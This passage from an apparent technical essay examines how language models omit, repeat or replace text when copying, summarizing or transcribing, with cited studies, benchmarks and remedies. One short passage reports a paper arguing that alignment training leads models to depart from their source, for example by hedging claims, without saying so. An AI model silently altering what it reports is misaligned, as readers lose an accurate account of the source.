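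Another of their tests varied repetition while keeping length constant. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus copied 1,000-letter strings made up of *a*s and *b*s. Each string began as a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, repeated to the full length. A program then switched each letter to the other one with a fixed probability between 2 and 30 percent. With blocks of four, a 2 percent probability leaves about 92 percent of the blocks intact (0.98^4), and a 20 percent probability leaves about 41 percent. All three models copied less accurately as more blocks stayed intact, at all four block lengths.

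This result is hard to explain without context matching. The strings with more random changes contain more information and would be harder for a person to remember, yet the models copied them better. The changes gave the models distinctive places to match. The score only measures whether the whole copy was right, not how many of the wrong copies had lost or repeated a block. Gemini ran with little reasoning before its answer and Qwen with none, and more reasoning might have helped.

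The most extreme repetition is a string of one letter. In a row of 300 *b*'s, everything the model has written so far matches the source in many places, so matching the output against the source can never determine when to stop. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Qwen3.5 ran on far too long with one such string, stopped early with another and returned nothing for a third string. It gave an empty answer in 69 of 250 trials with single-letter strings, in 43 of 250 with strings made of long runs, and in none of 250 with random strings. Running on resembles dittography and stopping early resembles haplography, though the errors are larger than any a scribe would make, and an empty answer has no scribal counterpart.

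The same study trained small models with RoPE on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, they copied 97 percent of random strings exactly, 81 percent of strings with long runs and 26 percent of single-letter strings. These are averages over three training runs, which differed widely on the single-letter strings. Since the models and the length were the same, repetition must account for the difference. The study also proves that failure is unavoidable in some simpler designs, where position affects attention only through an adjustment for distance that eventually stops changing. After enough identical letters in these designs, one more letter doesn't change the prediction at all because of rounding in the arithmetic, so a model that is still writing *b* will keep writing it. The proof doesn't cover RoPE.

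The evidence from long lists of numbers is less clear. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 long decimal numbers and asked for program code containing every number unchanged. With 100 numbers, 41 percent of 2,200 outputs were complete. With 300 or 500, none of the 4,400 outputs were. Longer lists gave the models more opportunities for error, but each number was also less likely to be copied. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied 100 percent of the numbers in lists of 100, 74 percent in lists of 300 and 36 percent in lists of 500.

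Repetition may have contributed to the omissions. In one version, every number in the source was wrapped in the word "Decimal" with a bracket and a quotation mark, so the characters just before a number never showed which number came next. But the scoring program only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the output, so its results did not distinguish skipping ahead from stopping early, and it ignored duplicates. The best output for 500 numbers contained 271 of them, and Haque and colleagues suspect a limit on output length or a tendency to stop early. Either cause would put this error in a different class, omission without repeated words at the gap. Stronger models can also copy long strings that have no pattern. In *When Copying Is Hard*, DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 99 percent of a set of random key strings exactly.

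### Where errors begin in filler text

Lorem ipsum, the Latin-like filler that printers use, is closer to prose but gives a model no meaning to rely on. Veitsman and colleagues generated 1,500 paragraphs of it, each about 500 tokens. They shuffled the words within sentences, doubled some words and repeated some sentences up to four times. Open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then copied the paragraphs.

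To find where each copy went wrong, the researchers used the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed for comparing protein sequences. It fills in a table of scores, one for each combination of a starting stretch of the source and a starting stretch of the output:

F(i, j) = the largest of F(i−1, j−1) + s, F(i−1, j) − g and F(i, j−1) − g

F(i, j) is the best score for aligning the first *i* tokens of the source with the first *j* tokens of the output. *s* is a reward if the two current tokens match and a penalty if they differ, and *g* is the penalty for a gap. The three options are to pair the two tokens, treat the source token as deleted, or treat the output token as inserted. Tracing the best choices back from the end of the table gives the alignment.

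Veitsman and colleagues then looked at the last matching token before each error. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different parts of the paragraph. Almost all errors began at ambiguous tokens, in every model they tested. In one example, the source ended with "dolorem tempora magnam." The model wrote "magnam", continued with "velit neque", and then wrote the whole last sentence again before stopping. Earlier in the paragraph, "velit" had followed "magnam". The model had apparently continued from that earlier "magnam", a jump back of the kind that produces dittography. The researchers found no other pattern in the errors.

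They had first tested their prompts on 500 passages from recent scientific papers. These passages were also about 500 tokens long, and some contained equations. Even the smallest models copied every passage without a mistake.

### How many errors would begin there by chance

Ambiguous tokens are common, so some errors would begin at them even if repetition had no effect. On average, a Lorem ipsum paragraph contained about 32 distinct ambiguous tokens and 40 distinct unambiguous ones. A token has to occur at least twice to be ambiguous, so the ambiguous ones probably fill well over half of the 500 positions. The right comparison is between the share of errors that begin at ambiguous positions and the share of positions that are ambiguous.

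The invented parish paragraph shows how much the two counts can differ. It has 64 words, 43 of them different. Only five of these are followed by different words in different places: "the", "water", "found", "lead" and "in". These five make up 12 percent of the different words but fill 22 of the 64 positions, or 34 percent. If errors fell at random, about a third of them would begin at one of these ambiguous words.

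The same problem affects the signature of losing the place, an omission that runs from one occurrence of a word to another. Suppose someone cuts a random stretch out of the parish paragraph, leaving at least the first word. There are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible cuts. The table shows how many of them would look like eye-skip by chance, depending on how many words have to match.

| Words before the gap that match the last words of the gap | Random cuts that qualify | Share |
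|---|---|---|
| At least one | 78 | 3.9% |
| At least two | 6 | 0.3% |
| Five | 1 | 0.05% |

The word "the" accounts for 66 of the 78 one-word matches. Also counting gaps whose *first* word matches the first word after the gap raises the number from 78 to 139, or 6.9 percent.

Suppose a researcher finds 200 omissions in copies of this paragraph, and 30 of them have a match of at least one word before the gap. Chance alone would produce about 8 such matches, so only the excess of about 22 is evidence that the model lost its place. A single omission that runs from one "tested the water after the" to the next is much stronger evidence than an omission from one "the" to another.

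Random cuts are also too simple a comparison, because models often leave out whole phrases or sentences, and these tend to begin alike. There are ten ways to drop one or more neighbouring sentences from the parish paragraph and leave at least one sentence after the gap. In one of the ten, the dropped text and the text after it both begin with "The", so a model that picked among the ten at random would produce a match 10 percent of the time without ever losing its place. A fair test would compare the observed omissions with random cuts of similar length that begin and end at the same kinds of boundary.

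### How far this applies to ordinary prose

A current model would almost certainly copy the hospital sentence correctly. Veitsman and colleagues found that their models copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, with or without repetition, and the passages from scientific papers are full of repeated words. In ordinary prose, the words further back usually distinguish one occurrence from the other, and grammar and meaning rule out many wrong continuations. Shuffled filler text and strings of *a* and *b* lack these cues.

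Even DeepSeek V4 Pro copied only 56 percent of the contract passages in *When Copying Is Hard* exactly. Contracts repeat whole formulas, but this repetition may not explain the low score, because the task was harder than copying. The model had to find the requested clauses in a longer text, reproduce them and put them into a structured format. Typical errors were a wrong token in the middle of a passage and a copy that ran on past the end of the clause. Sometimes a model stopped too early. One model, asked for a laboratory procedure from a scientific article, gave the first sentence and left out the second, which described the control cells.

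Few of the contract errors seem to have come from models losing their place. Three small open models copied on average only 14 percent of the contract passages exactly, but 95 percent after training on 658 examples of the task. This training did not change how the models represent position, so it probably taught them mainly what to extract, where to stop and how to format the output. Errors in copying repetitive strings are harder to fix with training. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, one of the same models, Qwen3-8B, still failed after further training on strings made of two symbols.

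The risk in real documents should therefore be greatest where long passages repeat almost word for word, as in tables, logs, legal schedules, program code and liturgical or scriptural texts. Pali scripture is one example, and omission was the most common major error in the model translations of it. None of the copying studies has tested whether rewording a repeated phrase in such a document reduces omissions.

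The question is even more open for paraphrases and summaries. A model that replaces the source's words can't find its place by searching the source for the words it has just written. It may match meanings instead, and could then confuse two clauses that are similar in meaning even if they share few words. In a summary, a missing clause between two similar ones may also be a permitted cut rather than an error.

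### Position encodings that make counting easier

One remedy is to change the architecture so that copying by position becomes the easy option. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* proposes 2D-RoPE, a method that treats text as a grid. Every token gets a row number, which goes up by one at each line break, and a column number, which resets to zero there. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, the hundredth token of the copy is directly below the hundredth token of the source. A head then only has to attend one row up in the same column, however long the source is.

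The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in their position encoding. At 1.4 billion parameters, after further training on copying, the RoPE model copied 22 percent of highly repetitive strings at a length of about 1,000 tokens and none at 4,000. The 2D-RoPE model copied 100 percent at the shorter length and 93 percent at the longer one. It scored about the same as the RoPE model on tests of common-sense reasoning (46.8 against 45.9).

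The grid depends on line breaks. When the researchers separated the source and copy with another character, most of the advantage disappeared, although a variant that learns its own rows and columns kept it. If the source has several lines, each token is still in the same column as its copy, but the number of rows between them varies with the number of lines, so part of the original problem returns.

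*Copying Under Repetition* describes a different encoding, which records each token's distance from a marker at the start of the source or of the copy. The distance is stored as remainders after division by several prime numbers. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, a distance of 100 becomes 0, 2, 1 and 9. Any two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 differ in at least one remainder, so the model can find the source token whose remainders match the next position in the copy. Small models with this encoding trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters and copied strings of up to 5,000 almost perfectly. At 5,008 letters, their accuracy on random strings was below 1 percent. Because the remainders start to repeat at 5,005, this sudden drop is good evidence that the models were copying by position.

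Nobody can add either encoding to a finished model without further training, and both studies tested only models far smaller than the leading ones.

### CopyGen

CopyGen, the method in *When Copying Is Hard*, intervenes during generation without changing the model's parameters. At each step, CopyGen finds the longest sequence of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. The length of this sequence is the grounding length. The candidate continuations are the positions in the source directly after each occurrence of the sequence.

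When the model has written "The nurse checks the dose before the infusion", the grounding length is eight words (again ignoring punctuation). Those eight words occur only once in the source, so the only candidate is the place where the text continues with the doctor. A search for "infusion" alone would have found two candidates. As long as the copy is correct, a match this long nearly always identifies one place. The exception is a source in which everything copied so far occurs more than once, such as a string of *b*'s.

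If the grounding length is at least five tokens, a small trained network decides whether to start copying, and another proposes how many tokens to copy. The original model then scores the proposed tokens one by one. For each of them, CopyGen calculates the source margin:

source margin = score of the proposed source token − highest score of any other token

A positive margin means that the model would have chosen the source token anyway. Most correctly copied tokens have a large positive margin. Wrong tokens inside a passage tend to appear where the margin is slightly below zero, and copying continues past the end of a passage where the margin is slightly above zero. A third small network therefore adjusts the margin up or down. In a made-up example, the model gives "begins" a score of 12.0 and the correct comma 11.6. The comma's margin is −0.4, so without an adjustment the model would skip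 the doctor. If the network adds 1, the margin becomes 0.6 and CopyGen accepts the comma. It keeps accepting tokens until one has an adjusted margin of zero or less.

The researchers tested CopyGen on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares CopyGen with fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) by the average percentage of passages that the models copied exactly.

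| Material | Model alone | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Scientific articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Program code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

The average rises by 18.4 points, a relative gain of 35 percent. Fine-tuning alone does much better, and adding CopyGen to a fine-tuned model then gains less than one point on real documents. It helps a fine-tuned model mainly by improving results on random keys and by increasing speed, since it can write a long stretch in one step. CopyGen also needs training on each kind of document. Training it only on articles and code left Qwen3-8B's result on contracts at 16.3 percent, the same as without CopyGen.

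Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from adjusting the margin. With Qwen3-8B, removing this adjustment lowered average accuracy from 77.0 to 60.5 percent, almost exactly what the model scored alone. The researchers also tried a rule that let the models write only tokens that continue a match in the source, but on average it did not improve accuracy (51.6 percent). Such a rule can't prevent eye-skip, because "begins" does follow "before the infusion" in the source. CopyGen's longer matches should help with this, but the researchers did not vary the amount of repetition, so nobody knows how many of the errors CopyGen prevented were jumps.

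### Leaving the copying to a program

The most reliable way to copy text exactly is to have a program copy it instead of having the model generate it. Models trained to follow instructions often do this without being asked. Veitsman and colleagues had to tell theirs never to write code, because otherwise they wrote a program to do the copying. Haque and colleagues recommend that the model plan the work and leave the exact reproduction to ordinary software. The numbers in their test, for instance, could stay in a separate file for the program to read. The software can also confirm that the copy is identical by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from every character of a file.

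The model still has to indicate what to copy, and repeated words can cause errors here too. If it marks the end of a passage with "before the infusion" and that phrase appears several times, the software may stop at the wrong one. The software should therefore reject any repeated marker and require a longer one, or use line numbers instead.

When a model edits a text, it can write only the replacement for the sentence being changed, while software keeps the rest as it was. The model then can't lose its place in the unchanged text, though it still can in the replacement. This doesn't help with a paraphrase or a summary, where the model has to write every sentence anew.

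## Leaving out material the source contains

A model that writes a summary in its own words also has to choose what to include. The closest scribal counterpart is the abridger, who shortened a text on purpose. Second Maccabees, for instance, is by its own account a one-book condensation of a five-volume history by Jason of Cyrene. Jason's work is lost, so nobody can tell what the abridgement dropped. Unlike eye-skip, abridgement leaves gaps with no repeated words around them, and the shortened text usually reads well.

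### When an omission is a corruption

A missing detail makes a summary corrupt if what remains misleads the reader, or if the task required that detail. "Ida Marsh found lead in the parish's water after the flood" agrees with the invented parish paragraph. But a reader who never learns that her brother later found none will probably think the water stayed contaminated. Leaving out the limewash does no harm, unless the user asked for everything that had been done to the conduit. (A lost "may" or "except" counts as strengthening instead.)

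Clinicians largely agree on what a consultation note must contain. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial products had written from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice based on this diagnosis but omitted the diagnosis itself. In another, the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status, so a reader can't tell whether anyone asked about allergies.

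### How often clinical notes leave things out

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, generated 450 notes by running 18 prompts and workflows, mostly with GPT-4, on 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note, and whether the note included the clinically relevant content of each transcript sentence. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The notes omitted clinically relevant content from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent), and 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) had unsupported content.

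The two percentages have different denominators, because a transcript had about 110 sentences and a note about 29. The average note contained 0.4 unsupported sentences and omitted 3.8 sentences from the transcript. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and they rated 44 percent of the unsupported sentences and 17 percent of the omissions as major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major unsupported sentences.

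The products that Fox and colleagues examined in 2026 were newer than GPT-4 but also left out source material. Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the 618 errors the researchers verified and occurred in 15.4 percent of the notes. Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors.

Much of this difference could come from the reviewers' standards. In the 2026 audit, two models tried to refute every suspected error, and a third decided when they disagreed. When the researchers replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors that a model accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. The companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports that 6.1 percent of suspected omissions survived the strict review, compared with 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications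 and 32.2 percent of suspected wrong doses. A reviewer can usually argue that a missing detail was dispensable, but a wrong dose is much harder to defend.

### Telling the causes apart

When a copy has a gap, a researcher can see where the text stops and resumes. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) counted 423 cases where the end of the copy was missing and 414 where the copy skipped a fragment and then continued. A summary rarely shows such a boundary, so to detect an omission the researcher has to change something and run the task again.

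| Suspected cause | Change | If the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | Reword one of two similar passages | The missing passage returns |
| Length limit | Ask for a longer summary | It returns without any other change |
| Position | Move the passage to the beginning | It returns at the same summary length |
| Apparent unimportance | Tell the model why the reader needs it | It returns in the same position and at the same length |

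The causes can also combine. A tight limit forces a choice, and position may then influence which passage loses.

In many experiments, models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to attention, which gives tokens near either end high weights whether or not they are relevant. But according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the effect can be marginal in practical retrieval tasks.

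Differences in how well summaries cover each part of a source can be small. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) scored how similar summaries were to the beginning, middle and end of their sources. The average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The summaries slightly favored the beginning, but they did not neglect the middle relative to the end. Some of this preference may be good selection, since many texts state their main point first.

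Reordering the input is a better test because the content stays the same. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a study by Olabisi and Agrawal that grouped tweets by dialect before they were summarized. The summaries could favour whichever group came first.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tested models that summarized several videos at once, with a set number of sentences for each. In one dataset, the middle videos scored 0.63 points lower than those at the edges when each video got two sentences. The gap was 2.60 points with four sentences and 3.70 with six, counting only outputs of the requested length. Longer summaries therefore did not stop the models from neglecting the middle videos. With only two sentences per video, every video lost so much detail that the difference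 was hard to see.

It is harder to test whether models leave out material because it seems unimportant. The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* compared summaries by ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot of the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a Greek king's debates with a monk. The summaries differed considerably, but all three left out an unnamed female follower, the only woman with an active part in the whole work. According to the article, such summaries risk repeatedly losing the same cultural elements. Three short summaries are weak evidence for this, because they also left out most of the other characters and events. The evidence would be stronger if longer summaries included men with equally small parts but still left her out.

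Training may also teach a model to leave out more than the user wants, if raters prefer short answers. Researchers could test this conjecture by comparing the same model before and after training on raters' preferences and counting the required facts each version omits, both with and without a fixed output length.

### Whether the model was about to write the missing item

A model that leaves a date out of a summary may have nearly written it, or may never have come close. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* investigated this by applying a method called the logit lens to open models as they summarized English news articles in other languages. A model normally converts only the numbers from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, showing which tokens are already likely at each one.

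For each layer *l*, the researchers then scored the omitted items, which were in the human summary but not in the model's:

S(l) = (1/|E|) Σₑ (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | l, t)

*E* is the set of omitted items, and *T* is the number of tokens in the output. *P* is the probability that layer *l* assigns to token *v* at position *t*. The formula sums the probabilities of all the tokens in each item, then averages over positions and items.

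The probability of omitted items stayed near zero in almost every layer, so it doesn't look as if a late layer suppressed items the model was about to write. By contrast, the probability of invented items in Qwen3.5-2B began to rise around layer 20 and jumped at layer 23, where the model also began to favour words in the target language. In Qwen3.5-9B, the jump came at layer 29.

However, the averaging weakens this conclusion. If a layer gave a one-token date a probability of 0.5 at one position in a 100-token summary and zero everywhere else, the date's score would be only 0.005. An item the model almost included would then look much like one that was never a candidate.

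A score near zero also doesn't mean that the model had no internal record of the date. The logit lens detects what a layer is ready to output, but a layer can hold information in other forms, such as the English name of a month when the summary is in Korean. A better test would be to train a small classifier to recognize the date from the layer's activations.

### Why missing text is hard for a model to notice

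A model could repair its omissions if it noticed them. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify missing text. They deleted about 10 percent of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave 14 models the original and shortened versions and asked which lines were missing. The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, with an average input of 5,000 tokens.

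The score is called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly listed + missed)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight of them plus four that are not missing, its F1 score is 16 / (16 + 4 + 2), or 73 percent. A model that lists the whole original finds every missing line but scores low because most of the lines it lists are not missing.

The best model at finding deletions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2 percent on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6 percent. No model scored above 40 percent on program code. Models found insertions far more easily. When Fu and colleagues added lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code.

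They attribute the difficulty to attention, which matches queries to the keys of tokens in the text, because a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens to match. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also reveals how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for any reader. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 64.9 percent on code, so attention to gaps can't be the whole difficulty.

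*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku were still far from perfect at finding deleted lines and better at finding inserted ones. All three got worse when the researchers put spaces inside some words, as faulty text recognition does, and partly recovered when spaces separated nearly every letter. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may be out of date.

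A capable model may also look better at finding omissions than it is. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a leading model reviewed lists of acceptable answers. In one set, it detected 64 percent of the omissions but also proposed additions to 54 percent of the complete lists. Small models recovered only 10 to 15 percent of missing entries. The paper concludes that more capable models are more willing to add entries but no better at finding the missing ones.

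### Checking from the source to the output

An entailment checker usually starts from the output:

support = statements in the output that the source supports / all statements in the output

An omitted fact appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Deleting a doubtful sentence can even raise the score, so a developer who trains a model to maximize support alone may teach it to leave things out. To find omissions, the check has to start from a list of facts in the source:

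coverage = listed facts that the output conveys / all listed facts

The parish paragraph contains six facts, counting each test result as one: the cistern, Ida's result, Tom's result, the possible origin of the lead, the limewashing and the taps. If the reader wants to know whether the water contained lead, they need both test results. In that case, three possible summaries would score as follows.

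| Facts in the summary | Support | Coverage | Required fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida's result, origin of the lead | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 | Tom's result |
| Everything except Tom's result | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | Tom's result |
| Both results, origin of the lead | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 | None |

All three summaries have perfect support. The second has the highest coverage but misleads the reader, while the third covers only half the facts but includes everything the reader needs. The checker should therefore report the average and list any required facts that are missing.

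*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether model judges detect omissions from clinical notes as well as they detect added or altered content. Fox and colleagues checked and repaired notes against the transcripts, then removed a fact in 293 cases and added or altered one in 202. Eight versions of a model judge scored the intact and flawed notes. They scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of cases with added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 percent of cases with omissions, where ties counted as half and guessing would give 50 percent. Telling the judges to look for missing information made them flag more notes, including more of the intact ones.

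Two methods did better by listing the facts first, though both still missed most of the notes with omissions. In one, a model extracted facts from the transcript without seeing the note, a second step graded their importance, and a third marked each fact as present in the note or absent. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. The other method put the whole procedure into one prompt and let the model reason at length. It caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent, but didn't name the missing fact.

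The same experiment shows why average coverage detects omissions poorly. Coverage averaged 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On a subset of the notes, a threshold on coverage caught 7.6 percent of the omissions. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6 percent, with the same verdicts and false alarm rate.

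This rule depends on deciding which facts are critical. When two leading models graded the same details without guidance, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, grading a larger set of details with written criteria, reached 0.66. Human notes are not a safe substitute for a list of critical facts. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one the most common discrepancy was a missing fact.

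### Required items, separate sections and a second pass

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what it must include. One of Asgari and colleagues' prompts asked for a concise note with all the relevant information. A later version also required symptoms the patient did *not* have, drug allergies and quantities, and specified a format for each medicine. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74, although both prompts demanded an "ultra-concise" style. In another series of prompts, major omissions fell from 61 to 0. The gain from the required items alone may be smaller, because the researchers changed several things at once and refined and tested the prompts on the same kind of consultation.

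Replacing the source with a list of facts can also increase errors. When Asgari and colleagues had the model break the transcript into short facts and write the note from those, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major inventions from 4 to 25. A fact the model leaves off the list can't reach the note. If the list were used only to check a finished note, a missing fact would just let an existing omission go undetected.

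Summarizing a long document section by section gives each section its own space, which should reduce the effect of position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) applies this idea to debates and notes that earlier attempts had mixed success. Giving every section equal space also works poorly if the important facts are all in one section. If Ida's and Tom's tests are in different sections, the model has to combine the partial summaries without losing either result.

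Rechecking a summary against its source helps only if the model has specific items to check for. The Digital Orientalist gave Copilot's summary of the *Milindapañha* back to it and asked it to list everything important that was missing. Copilot replied that the summary lacked "almost all narrative substance", but its list left out the female follower again. If it had made a list of the characters from the source before the comparison, it could have checked whether the summary mentioned each one, including her.

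## Replacing unfamiliar wording with familiar wording

Philologists call it trivialization when a copyist replaces a rare word with a common one. Unlike an omission, this doesn't shorten the text, and the sentence often reads better. One example is the change from *rumphea* to *rubens* in the homily about Judas. A model makes the same kind of change when it is supposed to copy the parish paragraph exactly but turns "limewashed" into "whitewashed".

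### The harder reading and its limits

The maxim that editors should prefer the harder reading depends on copyists turning difficult words into easy ones more often than the reverse. Rabbenu Tam, a twelfth-century Talmud scholar, defended difficult readings by arguing that students who correct a text don't do so to make it harder. Erasmus reasoned similarly in his notes on the New Testament.

The assumption is reasonable when a copyist deliberately corrected the text or didn't know a word. But a copyist can also misread an easy word and write nonsense, such as the lashed "breast" in Willis's melodrama, and nonsense is always the harder reading. Editors therefore prefer a harder reading only if it makes sense in the passage and could have led a copyist to write the easier one.

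The assumption behind the rule can be tested on a language model because the source is known. If it holds, when a model replaces a word, the new word should usually be one that would have been probable there even without the source.

### Expectation against the source's evidence

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A researcher can separate the influence of the source from that of training by computing the logits twice, once with the source in the context window and once with only the instruction and the output so far.

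Suppose a model is copying the parish paragraph and has just written "which the sexton had". The logits here are invented, and each word counts as one token. Without the source, "whitewashed" has a logit of 7.0 and "limewashed" 3.0, so training favours the wrong word by 4.0. With the source, "whitewashed" has 9.0 and "limewashed" 8.5. The source cuts the wrong word's lead by 3.5, but the model still writes "whitewashed" because it remains ahead by 0.5.

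The same calculation applies to a rare name, a technical term, an old spelling or a misprint that the user wants to keep. Rare names are also vulnerable because they usually consist of several tokens, and after the first one or two, a more common name may be the more likely continuation.

A model can also insert a specific fact from its training. *LEMON* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's errors from its attention, includes an article that credits the blues musician B.B. King with 30 Grammy nominations. The model Mistral-Nemo summarized this as "a 15-time Grammy winner". King did win 15 Grammys, so the number probably came from training. To test whether his name triggered it, a researcher could replace the name with an invented one and see whether "15-time" disappears from the summary.

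Sometimes a general expectation is enough to cause the error. In another example from *LEMON*, a database record lists a restaurant's outdoor seating and romantic ambience as false, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote a description that said the restaurant had both. The model could have made this error without knowing anything about the restaurant, because descriptions meant to attract customers rarely mention what a place lacks.

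### Sources that contradict what a model has learned

The clearest experiments put a false or unusual statement into the source. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) used two such tests. In NQ-Swap, the model gets a question and a document in which a random name has replaced the answer, and it should give that name. In MemoTrap, the model should finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". LLaMA-30B, an early open model, gave the name in the document 9.6 percent of the time and the requested ending 25.8 percent of the time.

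The first figure exaggerates the influence of memory. The same model scored only 23.8 percent even with the original documents, where memory and source agree, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly. FLAN-T5 XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 85.5 percent with the original documents and 73.0 percent with the altered ones.

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models about each fact in three different ways without a document, and counted the fact as known to a model only if all three of its answers were right. They then gave the models documents with a false answer. The models kept the answer they had learned in only 1 to 5 percent of cases. When a document named Lyon as the capital of France, all four answered "Lyon".

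Jiang and colleagues count "Lyon" as a failure because they want a model to resist misinformation, but it is the faithful answer for a model that is copying or summarizing the document. This evidence suggests that even small models usually follow a source that contradicts what they learned in training. However, a short question directs the model to the altered fact, which a long rewriting task does not do.

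*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a task closer to rewriting. Models turn database entries, each with a subject, a relation and an object, into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. For one comparison, the researchers told the models to treat every entry as authoritative and not to replace it with known facts. They similarly told the model judging the sentences to accept every entry as true, even if it was nonsense. Without this instruction, a judge with the same background knowledge as the writer might mark a faithful sentence as wrong.

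A model can also keep a doubtful claim but hedge it or attribute it to the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which adapts a model to its developers' standards of good behaviour, causes models to depart from the source without saying so. Its coding scheme has a category for outputs that replace "confirmed" with "suggests" or add "according to the document". A program that compares only names and numbers would miss these changes.

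### Obsolete letters in transcriptions of Russian print

In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) had 12 models transcribe images of 1,029 pages from 428 Russian books of the second half of the eighteenth century. Nobody had published a digital text of these pages, so the models could not have memorized one. The results differed from the modernized spelling that might be expected of models trained mostly on modern text.

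The books use the Civil font, which Peter the Great introduced in a reform that dropped several letters of the Church Slavonic alphabet. The models often put these letters back. GPT-4o did so in 59 percent of files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5 rarely did. The insertions followed patterns, with omega appearing in prepositions and prefixes, and the little yus, an old vowel letter, in the endings of reflexive verbs.

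This resembles hypercorrection, in which a speaker applies a rule where it doesn't belong, as in "between you and I". Trivialization alone can't explain it, because omega is far rarer in Russian than the ordinary *o*. Levchenko suggests that models learn from a mixture of historical texts without clear labels for their period, so archaic letters become a general sign of an old text. If so, the models wrote omega because it was probable in that context, even though it is rare in the language as a whole. The signature of this class should then be a replacement word or letter that is more probable in its context than the original. The replacement is usually, but not always, the more familiar of the two.

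The instruction may have contributed to the effect, because it asked for "the original Old Russian orthography" and "Old Russian" often refers to the medieval language. A longer instruction in Russian gave the book's date and explained that the Church Slavonic letters were absent. It reduced several models' error rates, but those rates cover errors of every kind and don't show whether the insertions became rarer.

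Models also modernized the spelling. The 1918 reform abolished the letter yat and the silent hard sign at the ends of words. Models kept 77 to 89 percent of the yats, depending on the model, and Claude models often left out the final hard sign. The same transcriptions therefore contain both archaizing and modernizing errors.

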